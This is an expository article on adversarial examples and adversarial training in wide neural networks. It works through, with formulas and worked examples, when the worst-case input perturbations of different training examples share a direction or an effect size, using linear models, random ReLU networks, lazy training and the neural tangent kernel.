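# Why worst-case perturbations look alike across training examples in wide neural networks

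## What does it mean for worst-case perturbations to be alike?

A small, well-chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. Adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. For each training example, it searches for the worst-case perturbation, which is the change within a size limit that most increases the loss (the measure of the network's error). It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples.

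This procedure doesn't require the perturbations of different examples to match. But in wide networks, which have many neurons in each hidden layer, they may lie along nearly the same line or change the output by nearly the same amount. Theorists have used such similarities to turn adversarial training into a problem they can solve analytically. Perturbations can be alike in several senses, though, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

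### A separate search for each example

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form that most later work uses, a minimum over a maximum. For $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i).$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of example $i$, and $L$ is the loss. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed size of a perturbation in some stated norm. The inner maximisation is over $\delta_i$ with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimisation is over the weights. The budget is a modelling choice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns that a ball in some norm does not fully capture which images look the same to people.

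Each example has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, and no constraint links them, so the search splits into $n$ independent searches. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) begin their analysis with this split in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. If all examples had to share a single $\delta$, the maximum would be outside the average, and its value would be lower or equal. The two values are equal only when one perturbation is the worst for every example.

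### The linear model, where the answer is exact

Take a linear model, whose prediction for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$, with the squared loss and a Euclidean budget. Write $r_i = w\cdot x_i - y_i$ for the residual, the signed error on example $i$. A perturbation changes the residual to $r_i + w\cdot\delta_i$, so only the part of $\delta_i$ that lies along $w$ has any effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\delta_i$ can range from $-\varepsilon\|w\|$ to $\varepsilon\|w\|$ and no further. The square is largest when the perturbation pushes the residual as far from zero as possible, on the side where it already lies. This gives

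$$\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|},$$

and the loss on example $i$ becomes

$$\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2 .$$

Javanmard and colleagues prove the same formulas in a different way, by maximizing a quadratic function over a ball. The data affect only the perturbation's sign, so the perturbations for all examples lie along the same line, which depends only on the weights.

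Let $w=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. The worst-case perturbation of every example is either $(0.3,0.4)$ or $(-0.3,-0.4)$, and it moves the prediction by $0.9+1.6=2.5$, so a residual of 1 becomes 3.5 and a residual of $-4$ becomes $-6.5$. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that even an example the model fits perfectly has a non-zero worst-case perturbation. Both signs do equal harm in that case because the residual is zero.

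Every residual grows by 2.5 in absolute value, but the squared loss rises by 11.25 on the example with residual 1 and by 26.25 on the example with residual $-4$. It is therefore better to measure the strength of a perturbation by the change in the model's output than by the change in the loss. The effect size is the change in output per unit of budget, which in this model is 5, the length of $w$, for every example.

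Worst-case perturbations can also be alike under losses other than squared loss. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) treats models whose loss depends on the input only through $w\cdot x$. The inner maximisation then reduces to choosing one number between $-1$ and 1, which sets how far to move along $w$ and which way. If the loss is convex in the prediction, at least one of the two endpoints is a solution.

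### A different norm gives a different direction

Suppose instead that the budget limits the largest coordinate of the perturbation, so each coordinate can move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently. The worst-case perturbation then moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$. It equals $\pm\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, with the sign taken coordinate by coordinate, and changes the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With $w=(3,4)$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the perturbation is $\pm(0.5,0.5)$ and the residual grows by 3.5.

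*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule for any norm and any convex, lower-semicontinuous loss. A worst-case perturbation moves the prediction by $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of $w$, which is the largest value of $w\cdot u$ over all vectors $u$ of size at most 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the dual of the largest-coordinate norm is the sum of absolute values.

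When the budget $\varepsilon$ limits only the largest change to any coordinate, many tiny changes can add up. If a linear model's weights have average magnitude $m$ and the input has $d$ coordinates, the worst-case perturbation moves the output by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows in proportion to $d$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this to argue that linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed with a budget of 0.25, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Because the model is linear before its final squashing function, the attack used a single pattern of signs, adding it to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other.

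The choice of norm also affects how similar two perturbations are. If a model's output has gradients $(1,\,0.01)$ and $(1,\,-0.01)$ at two inputs, the worst-case perturbations are almost parallel under a Euclidean budget, but under a largest-coordinate budget they follow $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which are at right angles. A measured similarity therefore means little unless the norm is also reported.

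### Why a nonlinear network breaks the equality

The simplest network in which the question becomes interesting has two layers:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each of the $N$ hidden neurons has a weight vector $w_j$ and an output weight $a_j$. The nonlinear activation function $\sigma$ is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A neuron is active on an input $x$ when $w_j\cdot x$ is positive.

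The role that $w$ had in the linear model now falls to the input gradient, the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. For the ReLU network it is the sum of $a_jw_j$ over the active neurons:

$$\nabla f(x)=\sum_{j:\;w_j\cdot x>0} a_j\,w_j .$$

Two inputs that activate the same neurons have the same input gradient. Johnson and Rim (2026) explain in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the network acts as a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) wherever the pattern of active neurons stays the same. When the patterns differ, the gradients generally point in different directions.

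In general no formula gives the worst-case perturbation of such a network. For a small budget, though, $f(x_i+\delta)$ is close to $f(x_i)+\nabla f(x_i)\cdot\delta$, which is linear in $\delta$, and the earlier argument goes through with $\nabla f(x_i)$ in place of $w$. Under a Euclidean budget this gives

$$\delta_i\approx \varepsilon\,s_i\,\frac{\nabla f(x_i)}{\|\nabla f(x_i)\|},$$

where $s_i$ is $1$ or $-1$, whichever increases the loss. Under a largest-coordinate budget the perturbation is approximately $\varepsilon s_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_i))$. The second version is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, who wrote it with the gradient of the loss. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, for a smooth loss, both versions come within an error of order $\varepsilon^2$ of the true maximum. To first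 order, the effect size on example $i$ is the dual norm of its input gradient.

In a ReLU network, the linear formula is exact if the budget is too small for any allowed perturbation to switch a neuron on or off. If a neuron's weight vector has length 1, a Euclidean perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ cannot switch it when $|w_j\cdot x|$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Johnson and Rim's experiments give a rough idea of how small the budget must be in practice. They trained networks on MNIST with a method that relies on this local linearity and never runs the inner search. For budgets up to 1.2% of the input's Euclidean length, their networks were as robust as those trained with a 40-step search. At larger budgets they were less robust, as one would expect once perturbations leave the region where the network is affine.

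Mądry and colleagues found that the correlation with the gradient weakens further as the budget grows, with some perturbations even pointing against the gradient. They ran an iterative gradient search from many random starting points around the same image. The searches ended at many different local maxima, with nearly equal losses but angles close to 90 degrees between them. So in a deep network with a large budget, a single image can have many almost equally bad perturbations in unrelated directions, and a comparison between two images partly reflects where each search started.

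### Three senses of similarity

Worst-case perturbations of different examples can be alike in three senses. They can be similar in direction, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1 or $-1$. They can be similar in effect size, meaning that they change the output by about the same amount per unit of budget, regardless of direction. The third sense is transfer, in which a single perturbation changes the prediction on many inputs. Such a perturbation is called universal, and the best-known cases come from image classifiers.

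In the linear model the first two hold exactly, which makes it easy to run them together. A network with two neurons is enough to separate them. Let

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),$$

and let the classifier answer "positive" when $f$ exceeds 2.3. Take two inputs whose correct answer is "negative": $A=(2,-2)$ and $B=(-2,2)$. Both have an output of 2. Only the first neuron is active at $A$, so the input gradient there is $(1,0)$. At $B$ it is $(0,1)$. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5 no neuron can switch, and the worst-case perturbations are exactly $(0.5,0)$ for $A$ and $(0,0.5)$ for $B$. Each raises the output to 2.5 and produces a wrong answer. The effect sizes are equal and the directions are perpendicular.

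The worst-case perturbation of $A$ leaves the output on $B$ at 2. But the vector $(0.354,\,0.354)$, which also has length 0.5, raises the output to 2.354 on both inputs and fools the classifier on both. It has only 71% of the worst-case effect on each input, so it isn't the worst case for either. The existence of a universal perturbation is therefore poor evidence that worst-case perturbations share a direction.

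Worst-case perturbations can also share a direction but differ in effect size. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$ has slope 1 where $x_1$ is positive and slope 3 where it is negative. For budgets too small to cross zero, all worst-case perturbations lie along the first axis, but their effect is three times larger where $x_1$ is negative. A shared direction also does not guarantee that a perturbation transfers between inputs. In the linear model with $w=(3,4)$, the perturbation $(0.3,0.4)$ raises the output by 2.5, so it does not change the decision on an input whose prediction is more than 2.5 from the threshold. It improves the prediction on any input whose worst-case perturbation has the opposite sign.

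### Signs, and what an average can hide

With two classes labeled $1$ and $-1$, an attack must lower the output on a positive example and raise it on a negative one, so $s_i=-y_i$. In the linear model, half of a balanced data set receives the perturbation $(0.3,0.4)$ and the other half receives $(-0.3,-0.4)$. The mean perturbation is zero, even though all the perturbations lie on one line.

The mean cosine over all pairs does not distinguish perfect alignment from none in a large data set. If the perturbations are perfectly aligned up to sign, two examples from each class give two pairs with cosine 1 and four with cosine $-1$, for a mean of $-1/3$. With $n$ examples split evenly between the classes, the mean is $-1/(n-1)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. Unrelated random directions also have a mean cosine of zero.

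One common remedy is to take the absolute value of each cosine. The other is to multiply each perturbation by its sign $s_i$ before comparing, which to first order means comparing gradients of the output instead of gradients of the loss. The two can disagree. For example, the function $|x_1|$ has gradients $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ on its two sides, which count as identical under the first remedy and opposite under the second. Absolute cosines also need a baseline, since their average for random directions is about 0.64 in the plane but about 0.03 in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image.

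With more than two classes, even a linear classifier can have several worst directions. Each class has its own weight vector, and the most efficient way to change an input's classification from $a$ to $b$ is to move the input along the difference between the two classes' vectors. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all classes. Similarity therefore has to be defined among examples whose perturbations involve the same pair of classes.

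### Width, and how far the weights move

The width of a layer is its number of neurons, which is $N$ in the two-layer network above. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (Moniri and Hassani, 2026) distinguishes three settings by comparing $N$ with the input dimension and the number of training examples. In a narrow network, $N$ is far below the input dimension. In the linear-width setting, all three quantities grow in proportion. In the infinite-width setting, $N$ far exceeds the other two. "Wide" can refer to either the linear-width or the infinite-width setting, and a theorem about one may not hold in the other.

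It also matters which weights training changes. The random features model is a two-layer network whose hidden weights $w_j$ are random and fixed. Training fits only the output weights $a_j$, so the hidden neurons respond to the same inputs before and after training. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) replaces the examples' separate effect sizes with one common value in this model.

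When training does change the hidden weights, a wide network can behave in two ways, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the lazy regime, each weight moves so little that the network acts as a linear function of its weights throughout training, although the many small movements together change the output substantially. In the feature learning regime, the hidden weights move enough to change what the neurons respond to. The scale of the output can determine which regime occurs. Simon and colleagues show this with a network of 200 neurons learning to imitate a smaller one. Its hidden weights grew and clustered around the smaller network's directions when the output multiplier was 0.1, but barely moved when it was 30, though the loss still fell.

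A lazy network is linear in its weights but nonlinear in its input. Two inputs can therefore activate different neurons and have different input gradients, so a lazy network need not have a single worst-case direction shared by all inputs, as a linear model does.

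## Why do different inputs get similar gradients in a wide network?

With random hidden weights, each neuron is active on about half of all inputs, so most pairs of inputs share many active neurons, though rarely exactly the same set. Whether the two inputs' gradients are nearly parallel depends on whether the contributions of the shared neurons add up or cancel. That depends more on the output weights than on the width.

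### A part that every input shares

Hassani and Javanmard study the random features model with hidden weight vectors of length 1 that point in uniformly random directions. With ReLU activations the network is

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\theta_\ell\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_\ell\cdot x),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the output weights alone and $x$ has $d$ coordinates. Let $W$ be the matrix with the vectors $w_\ell$ as its rows. Let $D(x)$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is active on $x$ and a 0 for each neuron that is not. The input gradient is then $W^\top D(x)\,\theta$.

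Only $D(x)$ depends on the input. It equals half the identity matrix plus half of a sign matrix $S(x)$, which has a 1 for each active neuron and a $-1$ for each inactive one. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla f(x)=\tfrac12 W^\top\theta+\tfrac12 W^\top S(x)\,\theta .$$

The first term is the shared part of the gradient, which is the same for every input. The second is the sample-specific part.

Each part is the gradient of one piece of the function. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=z/2+|z|/2$, the network is the sum of a linear function, $\tfrac12(W^\top\theta)\cdot x$, and a weighted sum of the absolute values $|w_\ell\cdot x|$. The second piece has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so its gradients at those two points are opposite. They cancel when the network's gradients at $x$ and $-x$ are added, and the total is $W^\top\theta$ for every $x$.

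In the two-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ from the previous section, the shared part of the gradient is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The sample-specific part is $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ at $A=(2,-2)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ at $B=(-2,2)$, so the full gradient is $(1,0)$ at $A$ and $(0,1)$ at $B$. The universal perturbation $(0.354,0.354)$ points in the same direction as the shared part.

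### How similar the gradients are

The relative lengths of the two parts determine the typical cosine between two gradients. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a published theorem. Hold $W$ and $\theta$ fixed, and let $x$ and $x'$ be independent Gaussian inputs. Each entry of $S(x)$ is equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$, so the sample-specific part averages to zero. Because the inputs are independent, every term in the average inner product vanishes except the one that comes from the shared part:

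$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')\big]=\tfrac14\|W^\top\theta\|^2 .$$

The squared length of a single gradient also includes the sample-specific part. Writing $s_\ell$ for the sign of $w_\ell\cdot x$,

$$\|W^\top S(x)\theta\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\sum_{\ell\neq m}\theta_\ell\theta_m\,s_\ell s_m\,(w_\ell\cdot w_m).$$

On average over $x$, each term of the sum is about $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\theta_\ell\theta_m(w_\ell\cdot w_m)^2$. The squared factor is positive and of order $1/d$. If the output weights have no large common mean, the products $\theta_\ell\theta_m$ have mixed signs and the sum nearly cancels. The average squared length of the gradient is then about $\tfrac14(\|W^\top\theta\|^2+\|\theta\|^2)$. In a wide network with a high-dimensional input, the inner product and the lengths stay close to their averages, so the cosine is about

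$$\frac{r}{1+r},\qquad r=\frac{\|W^\top\theta\|^2}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

The condition on the mean matters because, if all output weights are equal, every term in the sum is positive on average, and the terms add up to about $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\tfrac{N}{d}\|\theta\|^2$. The network's output is then roughly proportional to the length of $x$, so its gradient at each input points roughly along that input. With 99 neurons per input dimension, the cosine between the gradients at two independent inputs is only about 0.015.

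If the output weights are random and independent of $W$, the shared part is a sum of $N$ vectors with unrelated directions and signs. The squared length of such a sum is about the sum of the squared lengths, so $\|W^\top\theta\|^2$ is about $\|\theta\|^2$ and $r$ is about 1. The signs in $S(x)$ flip some terms of a sum whose signs were already random, so the sample-specific part is about as long as the shared part. Adding neurons lengthens both parts at the same rate, so the cosine stays at about $1/2$, an angle of 60 degrees, as the network widens.

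Now let $\theta=Wu$ for some fixed vector $u$ of length 1, so that each neuron's output weight is $w_\ell\cdot u$. In $W^\top\theta$, each neuron contributes $(w_\ell\cdot u)^2$ along the direction $u$. These contributions are never negative and average $1/d$, so they add up to about $N/d$. In $W^\top S(x)\theta$, about half of the neurons' contributions have their signs reversed, so they mostly cancel and leave a random vector of length about $\sqrt{N/d}$.

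To find $r$, note that $\|\theta\|^2$ is about $N/d$. The squared length of $W^\top\theta$ is

$$\sum_{\ell,m}(u\cdot w_\ell)(w_\ell\cdot w_m)(w_m\cdot u).$$

The $N$ terms with $\ell=m$ total about $N/d$, and the other $N(N-1)$ terms average $1/d^2$ each. Dividing by $\|\theta\|^2$ gives $r\approx N/d+1$. With 1, 9 and 99 neurons per input dimension, the cosine is about $2/3$, $10/11$ and $100/101$, or angles of about 48, 25 and 8 degrees. At the largest of these widths, the network is close to the linear function $\tfrac{N}{2d}\,u\cdot x$, which has the same gradient at every input, so the network's gradients are almost parallel.

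Width therefore makes gradients more similar when the output weights pick out a common direction, but not when they are random. When $N$ exceeds $d$, some choices of $\theta$ even make $W^\top\theta$ exactly zero. The network then has no linear piece, and its gradients at two independent inputs are typically perpendicular. The largest value of $r$ is about $(1+\sqrt{N/d})^2$, so with nine neurons per input dimension the cosine can be anything from 0 to about 0.94. In the linear-width setting, which Hassani and Javanmard analyse, the cosine for $\theta=Wu$ therefore approaches a value below 1, however large the network becomes.

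### The angle between the inputs

Independent Gaussian inputs in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, but two real images can be much closer in direction. In a random network, the angle $\varphi$ between two inputs determines how often a neuron is active on both. The neuron's response to the two inputs depends only on the part of its weight vector that lies in their plane, and that part points in a uniformly random direction. The neuron is active on an input if this direction falls in the half-circle centred on the input. The two half-circles overlap in an arc of length $\pi-\varphi$, so the neuron is active on both inputs with probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) uses this picture to compute how often two threshold units fire together. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks*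 (2019) states the same probability and uses it to estimate angles from how often pairs of outputs are positive together.

With random output weights, the cross terms between different neurons cancel on average. The inner product of two gradients is then proportional to the fraction of neurons active on both inputs, and the squared length of each gradient is proportional to the fraction active on one input, which is $1/2$. The cosine in a wide random network with a high-dimensional input is therefore

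$$\frac{(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi}{1/2}=\frac{\pi-\varphi}{\pi}.$$

It is 0.83 for inputs 30 degrees apart, $1/2$ for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones.

The width $N$ does not appear in this formula. The fraction of neurons active on both inputs varies between random draws of the weights, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt N$. Widening the network therefore makes the similarity more predictable without changing its expected value. The cross terms add a second fluctuation, of order $1/\sqrt d$, which shrinks only as the input dimension $d$ grows.

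The squared length of the gradient is also close to $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ at every input, so worst-case perturbations of the same size have nearly equal effects, even where the gradient directions differ by 60 degrees. These nearly equal effects make the robust training problem easier to solve.

When the budget limits the largest coordinate of a perturbation, the perturbations are less similar than the gradients. For perpendicular inputs, corresponding coordinates of the two gradients behave like Gaussian pairs with correlation $1/2$. Their signs agree two-thirds of the time, by the same half-circle argument, so the cosine between the two sign patterns, and so between the two perturbations, is $2/3-1/3=1/3$.

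The angle formula and the ratio $r$ fit together. At an angle $\varphi$, the sample-specific parts of the two gradients have a cosine of about $1-2\varphi/\pi$, while the shared parts are identical. Weighting them by their squared lengths gives

$$1-\frac{2\varphi}{\pi(1+r)},$$

which reduces to the previous formula when $r=1$. For two opposite inputs, a random network has a cosine of 0. A network with $\theta=Wu$ and nine neurons per input dimension has a cosine of 0.82.

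Random networks with more layers have less similar gradients across inputs. *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) gives a layer-by-layer version of the formula, in which each layer contributes a factor that depends on the angle between the two signals reaching it. In the infinite-width limit, these factors multiply. Two perpendicular inputs produce signals about 71 degrees apart after the first hidden layer and about 60 degrees apart after the second. The cosine between their input gradients is $0.50$ with one hidden layer, about $0.30$ with two and about $0.20$ with three. The gradients become less similar even as the signals grow more alike, because the two inputs activate different sets of neurons at every layer.

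### Nearly linear around each input

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Several groups have since proved similar results for random networks, with each result holding near a single input.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) fix an input $x$, choose the weights at random and follow the gradient downhill or uphill from $x$. With high probability, the output changes sign within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the input dimension. Their proof requires the gradient's norm to stay large along the path, but allows its direction to change. They also trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after scaling the images to norm 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial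 example within a distance of a few units.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one step is enough to find an adversarial example because the gradient barely changes direction. Their inputs have length $\sqrt d$, and they scale the weights so that the output and the length of the gradient are both of order 1. A step of constant length can then change the sign of the output, provided the gradient stays nearly the same along the way. They prove that it stays nearly the same over any distance much smaller than $\sqrt d$, which is more than a constant-length step requires.

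A step of length $R$ perpendicular to an input of length $\sqrt d$ turns the input through about $R/\sqrt d$ radians. By the angle formula, the cosine between the old gradient and the new one is then about $1-R/(\pi\sqrt d)$, which is 0.989 for $R=1$ and the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image. This estimate holds for a step chosen without looking at the weights. A worst-case perturbation depends on the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues have to bound the change in the gradient for all steps of a given length at once.

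*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to deeper networks, where the size of the region with a nearly constant gradient depends on the width of the narrowest layer. The paper also shows that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows polynomially with $d$ can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

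Both of these results put an upper limit on the width. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed it by proving less about the surroundings of $x$. They show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient at $x$, and leave other directions open. The difficulty is that the gradient depends on the same random weights as the function. Their solution is to split the weight matrix into the part that acts on $x$, which determines the neurons' states, and a perpendicular part that is independent of those states. In a two-layer network this gives

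$$\nabla f(x)=\alpha_{\parallel}\,x+\alpha_{\perp}\,z_{\perp},$$

where $z_\perp$ is a Gaussian vector with its component along $x$ removed. The first term has a length of order $1/\sqrt d$ and the second a length of order 1. Seen from a single input, the gradient is almost a random direction perpendicular to that input.

Convolutional networks apply the same weights at many positions of an image, so their weight matrices are much less random. Daniely (2025) proved in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth and any width have adversarial examples. The proof uses the geometry of the group of rotations and gives no method for finding the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) then showed in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that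 a single gradient step finds an adversarial perturbation with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input, this perturbation's length is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, essentially the shortest possible. In the region they consider, the gradient changes by at most a third of its guaranteed minimum length.

The theorems about gradient-based attacks hold under these conditions:

| Result | Network | Width | Depth |
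|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Constant |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | From about $\log^6 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | Two layers |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, smooth activation | From a constant to $\exp(o(d))$, which is subexponential in $d$ | Two layers |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Narrowest layer at least a power of the logarithm of the widest; the power grows with depth | Constant |
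| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected, general activation | Every layer grows without bound, at any rate | Constant |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth activation | Little growth from one layer to the next | Constant |

### Why local linearity does not give one direction

Each of these theorems fixes one input and then draws the network at random, so none of them compares the gradients at two different inputs. Daniely and Schacham average over inputs to conclude that most inputs have a nearby adversarial example, but the adversarial direction may differ from one input to the next.

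Bubeck and colleagues prove that the network is nearly linear over steps much shorter than $\sqrt d$. Two perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$ are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. For MNIST, which has 784 dimensions, that is about 40 units, while a step of a few units is enough to change the sign of the output. The nearly linear regions around two inputs therefore need not overlap, and the network can have a different slope in each.

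A different activation makes the point more sharply. Replace the ReLU with the absolute value $|z|$, which satisfies the conditions of Montanari and Wu's theorem. A wide random network of this kind has an adversarial example along its gradient at almost every input. But its gradient is $W^\top S(x)\theta$, with no shared part at all. Gradients at perpendicular inputs are nearly perpendicular, and gradients at $x$ and $-x$ are exactly opposite. More generally, if $g$ is a standard Gaussian number, the cosine for perpendicular inputs in a wide random two-layer network is

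$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(g)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(g)^2]}.$$

This is 1 for a linear activation, $1/2$ for the ReLU and 0 for the absolute value. The similarity of the gradients therefore depends on the activation's average slope, which local linearity does not determine.

The shared part of a ReLU network's gradient is enough to produce a universal perturbation. Bubeck and colleagues note that their ReLU proof also works for a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$, where $a_\ell$ are the output weights. This is the direction of $W^\top\theta$, which doesn't depend on the input. In a wide random network, its cosine with the gradient at a typical input is $\sqrt{r/(1+r)}$, or about 0.71. A step along it therefore has about 71% of the effect of a worst-case step of the same length, and a step 1.41 times as long has the full effect. One direction, with its sign chosen to oppose the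 output, can thus fool the network on most inputs, even though the worst-case directions of two perpendicular inputs are 60 degrees apart.

### After lazy training

In the lazy regime, a trained network's weights stay close to their random starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the single-step result to this case. It covers two-layer ReLU networks whose width is between about $d^{2.4}$ and about $\exp(d^{0.24})$, and in which every neuron's weight vector ends within $C_0/\sqrt N$ of its starting point, for some constant $C_0$. In these networks, for a given input of length 1, a gradient step of order $1/\sqrt d$ changes the sign of the output with high probability.

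The result holds simultaneously for all networks within that distance of the starting weights, so it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It covers adversarial training too, if the weights stay that close. For any distribution of inputs of length 1, at least 90% of inputs are then vulnerable to perturbations of size about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

They estimate that at most about $\sqrt N$ of the $N$ neurons can change state on a given input during lazy training. In their scaling, the initial gradient has a length of order $\sqrt d$, and training changes it by a fraction of that length that vanishes as $d$ grows. Training therefore barely changes the angles between gradients at different inputs, and gradients at perpendicular inputs still have a cosine of about $1/2$, as in the random network.

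That argument assumes $d$ is large, and it may not be large enough in real data. Wang and colleagues used $C_0$ between 10 and 40 when they trained networks on MNIST zeros and ones, and $\sqrt d$ is only 28 for full-size images. With these values, training could change the gradient by as much as the size of the initial gradient.

They also ran adversarial training while keeping the weights within a chosen distance of their starting values. With 1,000 neurons and a distance limit of 0.316, accuracy under attack dropped sharply once the budget passed about $5/\sqrt d$. In a second experiment, they fixed the budget at 0.2 on full-size images and varied the distance limit. Accuracy under attack fell quickly to zero when the limit was below about $25/\sqrt N$. With a limit slightly above that, they could train networks that withstood the attack completely. Robustness on this simple task seems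 to require the weights to move further than the lazy regime allows.

### The kernel formula for perturbations

For an infinitely wide network in the lazy regime, the input gradient after training has an explicit formula. The formula uses the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at inputs $x$ and $x'$. This kernel measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. At infinite width, with suitable starting weights and a small learning rate, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

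Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, used this to write down adversarial perturbations without training a network. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels ($1$ or $-1$), $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time. With squared loss, the average output of the trained network is

$$f_t(x)=\Theta(x,X)^\top c_t,\qquad c_t=\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\big)Y .$$

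For a largest-coordinate budget, the one-step perturbation of an input $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)^\top c_t\big).$$

The coefficient vector $c_t$ has one entry per training example and is the same for every input under attack. The perturbed example enters the gradient only through its label's sign and $\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)$, which describes how its kernel values change as it moves.

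Training time enters only through $c_t$. Early on, $c_t$ is close to $\eta tY$, so each training example counts in proportion to its label. As training continues, the inverse of $\Theta(X,X)$ gives more weight to patterns with small eigenvalues, which the network learns last. Tsilivis and Kempe found that these late patterns tend to be the fragile ones. For regression with a fixed input dimension, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that stopping at the right time achieves the best possible rate for the error under attack, whereas that error diverges for the minimum-norm solution that fits the training data exactly.

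Whether the perturbations share a direction depends on how much $\nabla_x\Theta(x,X)$ varies with $x$. For the linear kernel $\Theta(x,x')=x\cdot x'$ it doesn't vary at all. The gradient is $\sum_j c_jx_j$ at every input, where $c_j$ are the entries of $c_t$, and the exact alignment of the linear model returns. For a wide ReLU network with only its output weights trained, differentiating the kernel gives, up to a constant factor,

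$$\nabla_x\Theta(x,x_j)\;\propto\;(\pi-\varphi_j)\,x_j+\sin(\varphi_j)\,\|x_j\|\,\frac{x}{\|x\|},$$

where $\varphi_j$ is the angle between $x$ and the training input $x_j$. If $x$ is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, every $\varphi_j$ is close to $\pi/2$, and the first term contributes almost the same multiple of $\sum_jc_jx_j$ whatever $x$ is. The second term points along $x$ itself. It is small when the positive and negative coefficients balance, and it pulls the gradients of different inputs apart when they do not. Real images are often far from perpendicular, and then the weights $\pi-\varphi_j$ also differ from one input to another. Even so, $\sum_jc_jx_j$ is a direction that training can build into the output weights, much as $\theta=Wu$ did by construction.

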